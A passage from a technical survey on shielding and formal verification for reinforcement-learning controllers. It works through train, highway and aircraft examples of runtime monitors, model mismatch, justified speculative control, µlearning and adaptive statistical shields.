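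One ReLU produced two cases. A network with N of them can produce up to 2ᴺ, which is why verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Realistic envelopes add another difficulty. Stopping distances contain squares, and monitors combine many conditions with "and" and "or", whereas standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed format. Teuber and colleagues built a tool, NCubeV, that bridges this gap:

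1. It splits the condition into simple queries, each about one region of the network's inputs. In a study of aircraft collision avoidance, straightforward rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries. NCubeV produced about 19,000.
2. It encloses the curved terms between piecewise linear bounds, so that an existing verifier can process the queries.
3. The verifier returns regions in which the network might violate the condition. Within each region the network is a linear function, so an exact solver can determine whether the violation is real or only a result of the approximate bounds.

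For ReLU networks over given input ranges, this procedure either proves the condition or finds a genuine counterexample. It can also list all the regions that contain counterexamples.

In the aircraft study, Teuber and colleagues analysed eight networks that advise a pilot when to climb or descend. Each has 270 ReLUs, the largest size they verified. With the other aircraft in level flight, two of the networks were proved safe, each in under 25 minutes. The other six failed, and listing all their counterexample regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. In one case, a network reversed its advice right after advising a climb, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. The two safety proofs hold only when the other aircraft flies level, because both networks had counterexamples when it did not.

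### Two networks on a highway

Prebet and colleagues applied the same method to reinforcement learning. They trained a network to make a car follow another in a single lane by braking, holding its speed or accelerating. Their invariant requires enough distance for the follower to stop safely even if the leader brakes at full force and the follower brakes with only its guaranteed minimum force. The network failed verification, and so did a second one after they changed the training.

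| | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found with default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found with a hard-braking leader | 3,593 | 8,713 |

NCubeV produces one representative input for each counterexample region, and Prebet and colleagues started driving simulations from these inputs. The crash counts come from those simulations, so they do not measure how often the networks would crash in ordinary driving or how many unsafe states exist. If there was one simulation per region, about 4% of the original network's runs crashed with default traffic and 24% when the vehicle ahead braked hard. For the retrained network, the figures would be 44% and 79%.

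A counterexample need not lead to a crash, because the invariant allows for the worst the leader might do. If the leader keeps its speed, a forbidden acceleration may have no consequences. The criterion is also stricter than safety requires, since a network can fail in a state that it would never reach by itself. The simulations show, however, that many of the violations can end in a collision. Braking could have prevented all 538 crashes of the original network with default traffic. A few of the retrained network's crashes (181 with default traffic and 40 with hard braking) happened even under full braking, which Prebet and colleagues attribute to the simulator's coarse time steps.

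The higher counts for the retrained network do not show that it was worse, because several things had changed at once:

- In training, 80% of the starting states satisfied the invariant, and in each control round a car began an emergency stop with a probability of 15%.
- Training ran for up to 40,000 steps instead of the default 20,000, and Prebet and colleagues kept the best version, from step 22,000.
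- They made the network smaller, with two layers of 16 neurons, to speed up verification.
- They assumed brakes of a fixed strength, whereas the original specification allows weaker braking.
- They verified the network for two to five cars, compared with two for the original.

The retrained network never crashed in 1,000 simulated drives with hard-braking traffic. This result would normally support a claim that it crashes in fewer than about 0.3% of drives with starting states chosen the same way. But the starting points from NCubeV led to 8,713 crashes with a hard-braking leader. The ordinary tests gave almost no information about the dangerous states because those states were rare in the distribution the tests sampled from.

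### One proof per policy, or one filter for all policies

A network that passes verification needs no monitor to restrict it and no fallback action, which removes a point of failure. If a shield fails while the policy depends on it for braking, an accident may follow within seconds, whereas a verified policy would still brake.

Verifying the network itself requires a new proof after every update. Two to four hours per proof could be acceptable for an agent updated once a night, and if the new network failed verification, the operator could keep the previous one, which still has its proof. For an agent that learns while it acts, proving 100,000 updates at two hours each would take about 23 years. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs, while modern learning agents often have many thousands. The time needed to evaluate a controller monitor does not depend on the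 size of the network.

Ordinary training also seems to rarely produce networks that pass verification. Two of the ten aircraft and highway networks described above passed. Teuber and colleagues say the current bottleneck for further case studies is the shortage of networks that are safe over unlimited time. A failed verification identifies the unsafe regions, which can guide retraining, but the highway study shows that one round of better training may not be enough.

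Exploration raises a more basic difficulty, because a proof about the network's preferred actions does not cover the random actions that an agent takes while learning. Fulton and Platzer similarly say that methods that analyse a policy after training suit systems whose learning phase is not safety-critical. An agent that explores on a real train needs a filter even if every version of its network has a safety proof.

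The permanent filter is therefore a more practical basis for safety when the policy keeps changing. Training can still make the policy less dependent on the filter, for example by penalizing proposals that the filter refuses, although results from the larger grid world suggest that this may reduce performance somewhat. Verification is still useful for a policy that an operator intends to freeze, and for finding out how much a policy relies on its filter.

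Verification and shielding can also be combined. Pranger and Könighofer mention a method that first verifies the network, then activates the shield only in regions where the network was found unsafe. This avoids unnecessary checks while the network stays the same. But after an update, the unsafe regions may be different, so the shield has to cover every state again until the new network is verified.

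## When the world departs from the model

A permanent filter protects the train under every policy only while the train moves as the plant describes. Suppose the train from the earlier example is at 17.5 metres and travelling at 18 metres per second, with full braking at 2 metres per second squared and the end of its authority at 100 metres. The monitor blocks acceleration, so the train brakes, and the model predicts that it will stop at 98.5 metres. If wet leaves on the rails cut the deceleration to 1.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows from 81 metres to 18²/(2 × 1.5) = 108 metres, and the train stops at 125.5 metres.

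Every action on this journey was permitted. The acceleration to 18 metres per second had passed its test, and braking needs no test. Once the train was in that state, no policy could have prevented the overrun. The theorem is still true, but it assumes better brakes than this train had.

A designer who expects slippery rails can instead verify the envelope for the weakest braking. The highway model of Prebet and colleagues similarly lets the car brake at any rate between a guaranteed minimum and a maximum, and the proof relies only on the minimum. If the train's envelope had assumed a braking rate of 1.5 instead of 2, the monitor would have rejected the acceleration from 17 to 18 metres per second. The train would have braked at once and stopped at 96.3 metres. However, this approach makes journeys slower on dry days, and some day the rails may be worse than the designer's worst case.

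Changing the policy can expose an existing error in the plant model, just as it can expose a faulty monitor. On wet rails, an early policy that brakes from 17 metres per second still stops in time, but a later one that uses the whole envelope to save a few seconds will overrun. The plant model must therefore be correct for every permitted action in every state that a future policy might reach.

### Checking the last transition

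The model monitor is the part of justified speculative control (JSC) that tests the plant while the system runs. Fulton and Platzer illustrate it with a car that can either accelerate at rate A or coast. Slightly rearranged, the monitor for a round lasting t⁺ seconds, with position p and speed v, is

```
(t⁺ ≥ 0  ∧  a⁺ = A  ∧  v⁺ = v + At⁺  ∧  p⁺ = p + vt⁺ + At⁺²/2)
∨
(t⁺ ≥ 0  ∧  a⁺ = 0  ∧  v⁺ = v        ∧  p⁺ = p + vt⁺)
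```

Each line covers one control decision. Suppose A = 2 and the car starts at position 0 with a speed of 10. After one second of acceleration it should be at position 11 with a speed of 12, and after one second of coasting at position 10 with a speed of 10. If the car accelerates into a headwind and the sensors read a position of 10.5 and a speed of 11, neither line is true, so the monitor is false. The car is not necessarily in danger, because safety in this example only means that the speed never becomes negative, and the speed is still 11.

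A model monitor can evaluate a transition only after it ends, which may be too late to prevent harm. On wet rails, the square of the train's speed falls by 3 for every metre travelled instead of 4, so the predicted stopping point, x + v²/4, moves forward by a quarter of a metre. The train at 17.5 metres had 1.5 metres to spare and uses them up within 6 metres, or about a third of a second. At the next decision, one second after braking began, the train is at 34.75 metres and moving at 16.5 metres per second, whereas the model predicted 34.5 metres and 16 metres per second. The monitor is now false, but the predicted stopping point is already 102.8 metres, so the train would overrun even if its brakes recovered at that moment.

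Faster sampling would reveal the fault sooner. After a tenth of a second, the predicted stopping point is still below 99 metres. Earlier detection wouldn't save this train, though, because its only remedy is the brakes, which have failed. Early detection helps when the system has room to spare or a second remedy that doesn't depend on the same assumption.

### What to do after a mismatch

When the model monitor is false, JSC lets the learner choose from all actions. Fulton and Platzer argue that the restriction is then no longer justified, because it came from a model that does not describe the environment. In an example from their slides, the model predicts that a car will pass an obstacle, but the car's real path leads into it. An action inside the envelope can then cause a crash that an action outside it might prevent. They conclude that "unsafe speculation is justified when model deviates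 from reality".

When the model is wrong, the proof supports neither the permitted actions nor the forbidden ones. The best response depends on how the model is wrong. If a car is sliding on ice, full braking may be the worst choice, and steering in a way the envelope forbids may be the best. For a train on wet rails, full braking is weaker than the model predicts but still better than anything else.

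In the train example, a lot can depend on the response to a fault that appears early. Suppose the train brakes from 17 metres per second at x = 0, and the brakes again deliver only 1.5 metres per second squared. After one second it is at 16.25 metres with a speed of 15.5, instead of the 16 and 15 the model predicts, so the model monitor is false. From then on, the policy always proposes acceleration.

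| Response to the mismatch | What the train does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take the fallback action until someone has inspected the train | Brakes to a standstill | Stops at 96.3 m |
| Keep only the controller monitor | Brakes for nine more seconds, accelerates for one second at 95 m, then brakes again | Stops at 100.5 m |
| Permit every action, as JSC does | Accelerates | Passes 100 m after about 4.7 seconds, at 20 m/s |

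In the second row, the test for acceleration passes at 95 metres because it still assumes good brakes. In the last row, the restriction never returns because the model monitor also checks whether the last action was permitted. Accelerating at 16.25 metres was not permitted, so the monitor stays false as long as the policy keeps accelerating.

A learner whose reward penalizes overruns might brake instead. But as the Q-table example showed, a learner trained under JSC may rank forbidden actions highest because it has never tried them. The algorithm therefore lifts the restriction when the learner's estimates for the newly available actions are meaningless. Exploration could correct those estimates, but on a real train that would mean taking the previously forbidden actions.

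For a system that can stop safely, the fallback seems the better default. But if the monitor checks exact equations, the slightest measurement error violates them, and a train would stop too often to complete its journey. The plant model therefore has to allow for ordinary variation, for example with a range of braking rates, so that only a serious mismatch triggers the fallback. The choice is harder for a system that cannot stop safely, and the case for speculation is stronger there. Another possibility is to change the model, but then the envelope is no longer fixed.

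### Why a later match does not restore the guarantee

JSC restores the restriction as soon as one transition fits the model again. Suppose the train leaves the wet patch at 34.75 metres, moving at 16.5 metres per second. The learner chooses to brake, and a second later the train is at 50.25 metres and moving at 14.5 metres per second, as modeled. The model monitor is true, and the controller monitor permits only braking. Every later transition also fits the model, and the train stops at 102.8 metres.

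The induction carries forward two facts, that the last transition fitted the model and that the state is inside the invariant. A later match restores only the first. Fulton and Platzer's guarantee for a model monitor requires the monitor to be true at every step, but the loop in their algorithm checks only the latest step.

If the state is back inside the invariant and the world fits the model from then on, the proof applies afresh, because it uses nothing else about the past. A safer version of JSC would therefore restore normal operation only when

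`MM(previous, action, current) ∧ Inv(current)`

is true. For the train, this may never happen by itself. In the model, braking leaves the stopping point where it is and acceleration moves it forward, so no modeled motion can bring it back below the limit. Something from outside the model has to help, such as an uphill stretch or a control centre that extends the train's authority.

### Injected errors in the cruise-control experiment

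To test JSC when the simulator departs from the model, Fulton and Platzer repeated the cruise-control experiment with a fault. With 5% probability, the simulator moved the follower 2 units closer to the leader than the model allowed. They then ran the extracted policies from the same 12,848 starting states as before. After 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, the policies trained with JSC crashed from 3, 7 and 5 of these states, while the ordinary learner's policies crashed from more than 10,500 each time.

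Fulton and Platzer conclude that JSC can control reasonably well despite small perturbations, and they attribute all of its crashes to the injected faults. This explanation fits the mathematics of the model. Dropping back at full strength keeps r − w²/(2A) constant, where r is the gap and w the relative speed. If this quantity is below 2 when the shift occurs, the shift makes it negative, and no action within the model can then prevent a collision.

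However, the low counts are poor evidence for speculation. After 100,000 steps, the JSC policy fell behind the leader from 12,359 starting states, or 96%. A follower that is far behind and dropping back can absorb many shifts of 2 units. The experiment also didn't test a follower that took the fallback after a mismatch or kept its controller monitor, so the results don't show whether permitting every action prevented crashes or caused some of them.

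A second experiment gave the learner a goal during speculation. Fulton and Platzer turned the model monitor from a true-or-false formula into a distance between what happened and what the model allows. Whenever the state lay outside the model, the learner received a reward for reducing this distance. They counted the starting states that led to a crash:

| Probability of a shift | JSC | JSC with a reward for returning to modeled states |
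|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

The slides give 24 instead of 34 for the last entry, without an explanation. Fulton and Platzer read the table as a growing advantage for the modified algorithm, but the evidence is weak. If crashes from different starting states were independent, the difference between two counts of about 40 would vary by roughly nine between repetitions. A difference of 7 could easily be chance, and even 17 would need repeated training runs to be convincing.

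The idea suits mismatches confined to a region, such as an icy bend that the car can leave. It could backfire when a fault travels with the system. On wet rails, the train's engine behaves as modeled but its brakes do not, so a distance that measured only the physics would reward acceleration.

### A simulator that did not fit the model

Prebet and colleagues proved their envelope for a highway car from a written specification and wanted to use it as a shield in the simulator that came with the same case study. Although nobody had injected a mismatch, early experiments showed that the simulator diverged so much from the dL model that the model monitor would have switched JSC off in most of the state space.

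Some of the causes were mundane:

- **The meaning of "brake".** In the specification, braking always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default setting, "brake" lowered a target speed by one step of 5. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15.
- **Impossible speeds.** The simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above the maximum.
- **Coarse time steps.** The simulator advanced the cars in short steps instead of solving the equations of motion. In one example, a car crashed under full braking with 10 steps per second but not with 100.

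The effect of time steps is easy to reproduce with the train. If a simulator updates the position ten times a second using the speed at the start of each step, a train braking from 18 metres per second travels 81.9 metres instead of 81. An envelope with less than 0.9 metres to spare would then fail in the simulator, even though the proof is correct.

Prebet and colleagues changed the action setting so that the "brake" action caused braking, and trained a new network. They also replaced the model monitor with a weaker check that tests only whether the current state satisfies the invariant. They widened its speed limits so that the simulator's impossible speeds would not deactivate the shield.

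This check determines whether the envelope can still keep the car safe from its present state, which a later match with the model does not establish. But it gives less warning than the model monitor. When the train had braked for one second from x = 0 on wet rails, the model monitor was already false, while the predicted stopping point was only 76.3 metres, well inside the invariant. An invariant check would stay true until the spare distance was gone. It was usable here because it ignores harmless mismatches, but it also ignores the early signs of a harmful one.

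They then compared the network alone with two protected versions in 1,000 simulated drives each, all starting inside the invariant. One protected version followed the VeriPhy design and replaced refused actions with the fallback. The other used JSC to pick the permitted action that the network scored highest. In the hard test, the car in front made an emergency stop and the follower could use only its guaranteed minimum braking force.

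| Hard-braking leader | Average reward | Drives ending in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 5.44 | 99.6% |
| Fallback for refused actions | 16.47 | 0% |
| JSC with the invariant check | 16.47 | 0% |

The network had learned in traffic where cars rarely braked hard and its own brakes always worked at full strength. The dL model allows the car ahead to brake abruptly or gently, and the network's own car to brake with any force down to the guaranteed minimum. The proof covers that whole range, of which the training data covered only a small part, so the envelope could prevent crashes in situations the network had hardly ever encountered.

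Prebet and colleagues report that in ordinary traffic, JSC also caused no crashes and matched the best reward. JSC held its speed in 6.3% of time steps, while the other protected version, which has the fallback, never did.

The zero counts are good evidence that the remaining differences between the simulator and the model didn't matter from these starting points. They don't show what either version would do with brakes weaker than the guaranteed minimum, because the test didn't include any. Prebet and colleagues blamed the simulator for the mismatch because a specification document supported their model, but they point out that such a document may not exist in other cases. On a real road, any mismatch is an error in the model.

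### Errors in what the agent sees

A monitor can also go wrong when the brakes work perfectly but the sensors give it the wrong state. Hunt and colleagues, whose agents learn from images, deal with this by assuming that their detector places every safety-relevant object within a distance ε of its true position.

Their simplest example is a robot that approaches a fixed obstacle. If the detector may misplace each of them by ε/2, the measured gap d may be wrong by ε, so the robot may choose acceleration a only if

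`2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)`

This is the train's test with ε subtracted from the available distance. At 17 metres per second with 100 metres left, the right-hand side for a = 1 is 394, which corresponds to 98.5 metres, so the train may accelerate if ε is less than 1.5 metres and has to brake otherwise. A less accurate sensor has a larger ε, which makes the agent more cautious without making it less safe.

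Besides this bound, Hunt and colleagues' theorem assumes that the plant allows the sequence of *detected* positions. A detector accurate to within half a metre can still violate this assumption. If its error changes from half a metre short to half a metre long between two images, the object seems to have moved a metre further than it did, and the plant may not allow that movement.

For a system like the train, a different argument avoids the problem. If the test passes with ε subtracted from the measured distance, it also passes for the true distance. The action is therefore inside the envelope for the true state, and the usual induction over true states holds, provided that the measured speed is accurate or has its own margin. No margin can cover an object that the detector misses completely, because there is no detected position to apply it to.

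Hunt and colleagues' system has no model monitor, so it never lifts the restriction. When the controller monitor rejects an action, the system substitutes a random permitted one. They compared the system with the same learning algorithm without protection, counted unsafe actions during training, and reported medians over at least four runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions, unprotected | Unsafe actions, protected | Final reward, unprotected | Final reward, protected |
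|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect some symbols and avoid others | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow a car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

These results show that an envelope can work with estimated positions instead of exact ones from the simulator, with little or no loss of reward. They are weak evidence that it would work with cameras on real roads, because the objects had a constant size and appearance, and a single picture of each was enough to train the detector. Hunt and colleagues suggest testing the detector against inputs designed to fool it.

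Their design suits a policy that keeps changing because they train the detector beforehand and keep it separate from the policy. Policy updates cannot alter the monitor's measurements.

### A driving system measured against a dL model

The experiments so far used small simulators, most of them built for research on learning. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) measures how well a dL model fits Autoware, an open-source driving system that also runs on real vehicles. The study involves no learning. Its conventional controllers steer towards a point ahead on the planned path and adjust the speed to match a target.

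Ishii adapted a model that Bohrer and colleagues developed for ground robots. In the model, a vehicle approaches a waypoint, which is a point on the path with a target speed. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that the vehicle stays within ε of an arc leading to the waypoint and has roughly the right speed whenever it is within ε of the waypoint. He also proved that suitable control can always get the vehicle to the waypoint. The theorems do not cover collisions.

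He then had Autoware drive 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, in a lightweight simulator and in AWSIM, which uses a physics engine. A script divided the recordings into stretches that each ended at a waypoint, more than 2,600 from the lightweight simulator and about 2,000 from AWSIM. It checked whether each stretch began in a state the model allows and whether the states and commands met the model's constraints throughout. The results below allow a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed.

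| Stretch of driving | Lightweight simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Began outside the model's initial condition | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Met every constraint and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met every constraint but missed the waypoint | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Broke a constraint but reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a constraint and missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The third row was zero for every tolerance Ishii tried, so whenever the constraints held, the vehicle did what the theorem predicts. But about a sixth of the driving in one simulator and almost a quarter in the other fell outside the model. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres instead of 20, the share that met every constraint and reached the waypoint fell to 63.9% and 43.7%. Acceleration caused some of the violations. Ishii had set the model's limit at 1.5 metres per second squared, above the controller's nominal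 limit of 1, but the recordings still contained values up to 2.5.

The true fit may be somewhat worse than the table shows, because 7 routes in the lightweight simulator and 19 in AWSIM failed without producing a recording. The script checked states and commands but not whether each movement followed the plant's differential equations, so it tested the physics only indirectly, by whether the vehicle arrived.

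These figures mean that a shield on such a vehicle would routinely encounter mismatches, and its response to them would affect much of the driving. If it applied JSC's response to every violated constraint, it would repeatedly leave the learner unrestricted in ordinary traffic. The percentages also come from only one pair of controllers with mostly default settings. A learning controller in the same vehicle would have its own percentages, and an update could change them by taking the vehicle into faster or tighter bends, even if the vehicle and the model stayed the same.

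## Updates that change more than the policy

When engineers release new network parameters for the train, they might also install a larger network, a stronger motor or a different position sensor, or introduce a speed limit. Such changes can break two of the six premises: that the envelope stays fixed while the policy changes, and that every executed action has passed the monitor.

### Which updates need new proof work

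The train's theorem depends on the constants A, B, T and e, the equations of motion, the list of permitted actions and the condition x ≤ e. The operator can replace the network's parameters, its architecture, its reward or its whole learning algorithm without changing any of these, but an update that does change one of them needs more work.

| Update | What it changes | What the operator has to do |
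|---|---|---|
| New parameters, architecture, reward or learning algorithm | Nothing in the theorem | Nothing |
| Slower network | The reaction time T | Enter the new T in the monitor, or enforce the old one with a timer |
| Stronger motor | The constant A | Enter the new A in the monitor |
| Additional brake | The permitted actions, and perhaps the plant | Extend the envelope, prove it again, and send the new commands through the monitor |
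| New position sensor | The numbers the monitor reads | Find a bound on the sensor's error and build it into the test |
| Heavier train or steeper line | The plant | Enter a weaker braking rate, or prove a new model |
| New speed limit | The condition "safe" | Write and prove a new envelope |

Suppose the train is at x = 0 and moving at 17 metres per second, with A = 1, B = 2, T = 1 and e = 100 as before. The monitor permits acceleration because the predicted stopping point is 98.5 metres. If a new network drives more smoothly but needs 1.5 seconds to compute each decision, the train accelerates for half a second longer than the T used in the prediction. Even with full braking afterwards, it stops at 112.2 metres.

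T is a symbol in the proof, so the theorem also covers T = 1.5. The operator only has to change the value of T in the monitor, which then rejects the acceleration. A timer outside the network is more robust than updating T by hand. If no proposal arrives in time, the timer triggers the fallback action, so a slow network makes the ride worse without making it less safe.

A stronger motor is a similar case. With A = 1.5 and the old monitor, the train would stop at 103.3 metres. An additional brake is different, because the envelope contains no action for it. A correct monitor refuses every command that uses the new brake, so the train stays safe but gets no benefit from it. If engineers connected the network directly to the brake controls, the network could release brakes that the monitor had applied, and the premise that every executed action has passed the monitor would be false.

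Even if the train itself doesn't change, a new sensor can cause an overrun if its error is larger than the margin built into the test. If a speed limit of 17 metres per second were added, the old theorem would still be true, but it doesn't cover speed, and the old monitor would let the train accelerate to 18.

The timing of an update matters too. The invariant, x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, depends on B and e but requires only that A and T be positive, so the operator can change A or T mid-journey. Lowering B can immediately put a moving train outside its invariant, as the fall from 2 to 1.5 did on the wet rails. A stationary train's stopping point is its current position whatever the value of B, so a station is a good place to couple extra wagons and update the monitor.

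### Keeping several models

If an update changes the physics, the designer needs a new plant, new permitted actions that follow from it, and a new proof. Fulton and Platzer's 2019 work on off-model learning automates part of this with verification-preserving model updates, which are procedures that take a model and its proof and return a changed model with a matching proof.

A procedure can update a model and its proof together because KeYmaera X can store the proof as a short program that rebuilds it. For a car that must stop before an obstacle, the program moves the initial condition into the assumptions, applies induction with an invariant, and leaves the rest to automatic proof search. The invariant is that the remaining distance exceeds v²/(2B), the stopping distance at speed v and braking rate B. If measurements give a value for B, one procedure in Fulton and Platzer's library substitutes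 it in both the model and the proof program. Others add a disturbance to the equations of motion and adjust the controller's tests, or turn a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. Another constructs a linear model, a controller and a proof from recorded data alone.

The new model can have a valid proof and still be inaccurate. Fulton and Platzer's algorithm, µlearning (model update learning), therefore starts with a set of candidate models prepared in advance, each with its own proof and monitors. At each decision, it removes every model whose model monitor rejects the last transition, then offers the learner only actions allowed under all remaining models.

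Their safety theorem has four conditions:

1. In every state, all remaining models have at least one permitted action in common.
2. The agent takes only actions that all remaining models permit.
3. A model stays in the set as long as it fits the observed transitions.
4. One of the initial models is accurate.

The algorithm never removes the accurate model, because that model fits every transition. Every executed action is therefore permitted in the accurate model, and the usual induction for that model shows that every state reached is safe. As with justified speculative control (JSC), the learner's `choose` and `update` functions can be anything.

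Suppose the train has one model for dry rails, with a braking rate of 2, and one for wet rails, with a rate of 1.5. At x = 0 and 17 metres per second, the dry model permits acceleration but the wet model predicts a stop at 125.5 metres, so the train brakes. One second later the sensors read 16 metres and 15 metres per second. These readings match the dry model but not the wet model, which predicted 16.25 and 15.5, so the algorithm removes the wet model. The train may now accelerate, since the dry model predicts a stop at 95.5 metres.

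But one second of dry rail is weak evidence about the rail ahead. If the train accelerates and the rails are wet from there on, it will stop at 116.8 metres. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither model was accurate for a line that is dry in one place and wet in another. An accurate model would let the braking rate vary between 1.5 and 2. If the designer includes this third model, no observation on such a line will remove it, and the train will always have to allow for the weaker braking.

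Another risk is that all the models are wrong, in which case observations may remove every one of them. µlearning allows an action if all remaining models permit it, so when no models remain, it allows every action. The learner is then unrestricted, as in JSC after a mismatch, but here the restrictions never return because µlearning doesn't restore removed models.

Removing wrong models gives the agent more freedom, so Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that sometimes chooses actions as experiments. They prove that the set of models shrinks to the accurate one with probability 1 if, in every state and for each wrong model, some action is safe in all models and would rule that model out. An agent that rules out some model whenever it can may still fail to identify the accurate one. In their counterexample, the agent sets x to 0 or 1 once, and x then changes at an unknown rate, which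 is 0, 5 or x itself. Choosing 1 would distinguish all three rates, but if the agent chooses 0 and x stays at 0, it rules out only the rate 5 and can never distinguish the other two.

In the main µlearning experiment, one car followed another while an unknown factor multiplied their relative acceleration. The factor stayed the same within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, JSC caused 204 crashes, while µlearning caused none and earned more reward. The comparison shows the value of having the right model among the candidates, which µlearning had and JSC, with its single model, did not. It doesn't test what happens when the right model is missing from µlearning's candidates.

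A finite list almost never contains the exact value of a quantity such as a braking rate. Fulton and Platzer mention that the designer can restrict the parameter to a list of values or add a method that identifies it. The alternative is to prove the envelope for a range of values at once.

### One proof for a family of models

Feng and colleagues put the unknown quantities into the proof as symbols and let the controller use bounds on them. In one of their train models, the driver commands an acceleration u, but the train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The controller knows a lower bound for θ and an upper bound for φ. If it commands full braking, u = −B, the train slows at a rate of at least

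`b = (lower bound of θ) × B − (upper bound of φ)`

The invariant requires b > 0 and x + v²/(2b) ≤ e, which is the stopping-point condition with the guaranteed braking rate b in place of B. Feng and colleagues prove it for all values of the bounds and all θ and φ within them. As measurements arrive, the program updates the bounds and the monitor becomes more permissive, but the proof stays the same.

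Changing the invariant during a journey could leave the train outside it, as happened when B fell from 2 to 1.5. Feng and colleagues rule this out by also requiring a proof that tighter bounds never remove a state from the set that satisfies the invariant. Suppose B = 2, and θ is initially known to be at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.1. The guaranteed braking rate is 1.5, and at x = 0 and 17 metres per second the predicted stopping point is 96.3 metres. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.95 and lower the bound on φ to 0.05, the rate becomes 1.85 and the stopping point moves back 18 metres to 78.1 metres. Every state that satisfied the invariant before the update still satisfies it.

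Constants such as θ and φ don't solve the problem of the wet patch, where braking changes along the line. A second train model deals with a similar problem, a track whose slope varies. The real acceleration is a + f(x), where f(x) is the unknown effect of the slope at position x. The designer has to supply an upper limit F that holds everywhere and a constant k that limits how much f can change per metre. A bound measured at one place then loosens by k for every metre the train travels, so if k is 0.01, a bound of 0.2 becomes 0.3 after ten metres. In µlearning, by contrast, a conclusion drawn from a single second of braking is permanent.

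### The failure budget

Measurements are noisy, so the bounds can be wrong. Feng and colleagues assume noise with a known distribution, for example a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the train measured the value ωᵢ at position xᵢ, and gives each measurement a weight λᵢ so that the weights add up to 1, then

`f(x) ≤ Σ λᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + σ z √(Σ λᵢ²)`

holds with probability at least 1 − ε. The number z depends on ε and is about 5.6 for ε = 10⁻⁸. With σ = 0.1, the last term is 0.56 for a single measurement and 0.11 for 25 measurements with equal weights. Using more measurements therefore reduces the effect of noise, but older ones come from further away, which increases the term with k.

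Each such estimate may fail with its own probability ε, which the shield deducts from a failure budget. The budget starts at the total probability of failure the designer will accept, typically about one in a million. Once the budget runs out, the shield makes no more statistical estimates, but the agent can continue to act safely indefinitely. Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe with probability at least 1 minus the initial budget, provided that the environment and the noise fit the model and the starting state satisfies the invariant. Only estimates reduce the budget, so the number of policy updates does not affect it.

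Feng and colleagues let an inference policy, which can be another learned network, decide how much of the budget to spend at each step and how to weight the measurements. The proof allows any choice, but the policy's inputs may include only where and when the train made measurements, not the measured values. Otherwise it could select the most favourable measurements. Using only the lowest of 25 measurements from the same place, for example, would raise the chance of an invalid bound from ε to about 25ε. For a similar reason, the shield must not reuse a measurement in a later control round, because the train's new state can depend on that measurement and so reveal information about it.

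This creates a new way for an update to break the guarantee. For example, an engineer might add raw accelerometer readings to a learned policy's inputs, hoping for a smoother ride. The envelope, monitor and plant are unchanged, but the statistical argument no longer holds if those readings also feed the estimates.

Feng and colleagues tested the varying-slope model on randomly generated tracks. The agent trained for 400,000 steps in episodes of at most 100 steps, with a budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode. That budget would limit the probability of any failure over 4,000 episodes to 0.04%. The figures below are averages over three training runs on tracks whose slope could change quickly relative to the sensor noise.

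| Agent | Reward after training | Crashes during training |
|---|---|---|
| Unshielded | 10.0 | 102.7 |
| Shield with fixed bounds | 5.8 | 0 |
| Adaptive shield | 9.1 | 0 |

The adaptive shield recovered almost 80% of the reward lost with the fixed one. On smoother tracks with noisier sensors the rewards were similar (9.5, 5.8 and 9.1), and the learned inference policy did about as well as the best hand-written rule in both settings. The theorem predicts the absence of crashes. On a real line, the designer would have to justify the values of k, F and σ. If a landslip or a faulty sensor makes one of them wrong, the budget doesn't cover the error.

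The proof work was moderate. Across four case studies, 27 of the 32 proof obligations needed little or no human help, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour.

### Shields that learn from the agent's experience

If no one can supply a model with justified bounds, the program can estimate the shield from experience. Two 2026 papers do this, and in both the guarantee depends more on what the agent learns.

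In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The program counts the transitions it observes while the agent learns, and every 1,000 episodes it re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield. The shield permits an action if the agent could still stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action meets this standard, the shield permits the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

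The agent collects the data itself, so the shield depends on the policies the agent followed while collecting it. A cautious estimate treats rarely visited states as dangerous, and the shield keeps the agent away from them, so the estimate never improves. In an aircraft task, for example, the shield sometimes kept the agent on an imperfect route it had happened to find first.

To escape this loop, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield when it explores. In 5% of steps, it picks at random from all actions, including forbidden ones. This violates the premise that every executed action has passed the monitor. A train that chose between two actions once a second would accelerate at random, without a check, about every 40 seconds.

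Their results show that safety can depend heavily on how often the program recomputes the shield during training. In the aircraft task, the final policy had a 12.9% chance of an unsafe episode when the program recomputed the shield every 250 episodes, and a 7.0% chance when it did so every 2,000. In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, moving to the longer interval raised the chance from 0.0% to 8.2%. Without a shield, the policy learned in the gravity task was far worse, with 99.2% of episodes unsafe.

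The paper compares three methods of estimating the probabilities, and only one gives a guarantee from finite data. That method divides its permitted error among the transitions but not among successive shields, so the stated confidence seems to apply to each shield separately. Feng and colleagues instead count every new estimate against a single error budget.

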